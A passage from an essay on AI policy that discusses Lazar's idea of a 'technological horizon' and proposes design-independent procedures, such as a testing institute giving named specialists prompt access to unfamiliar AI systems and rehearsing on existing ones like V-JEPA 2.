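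However, he applies this defence only within the "technological horizon", his term for the futures that people can understand reasonably well from current technology and institutions. He thinks speculating beyond it is probably a bad strategy in general, because such speculation seldom recommends any particular action and better evidence will make most of it redundant. He believes transformative AI is probably within the horizon, because if it comes in the next decade, its architecture should resemble today's about as much as DeepSeek's R1 resembles GPT-2. Both are transformers, but only R1 is a reasoning model, and their abilities are very different. A similar architecture alone is therefore a weak reason to think that a future system will be easy to understand.

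If the next design can't be foreseen, detailed plans for it will probably be wasted, as Lazar's argument implies. General preparation avoids this problem but may be too vague to be useful. An official told to "build capacity" still has to work out whom to hire and what to do first, and a government can claim to have built capacity no matter what it has done.

It may help to write specific procedures that don't assume a particular design. Lazar suggests that philosophers prepare something like the standard operating procedures that emergency services use, which people could adapt at short notice. A testing institute could do the same. For example, it might require that when a developer reports a system the usual tests don't fit, three named specialists get access within a week, and the system stays off the public internet until they report their findings.

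The institute could rehearse this on unfamiliar systems that already exist, such as V-JEPA 2, which learned from video, or a neural operator that forecasts the weather. Its staff would have a week to find out what the system can do and how it might fail. They would soon discover which of their tests work only on systems that can hold a conversation.
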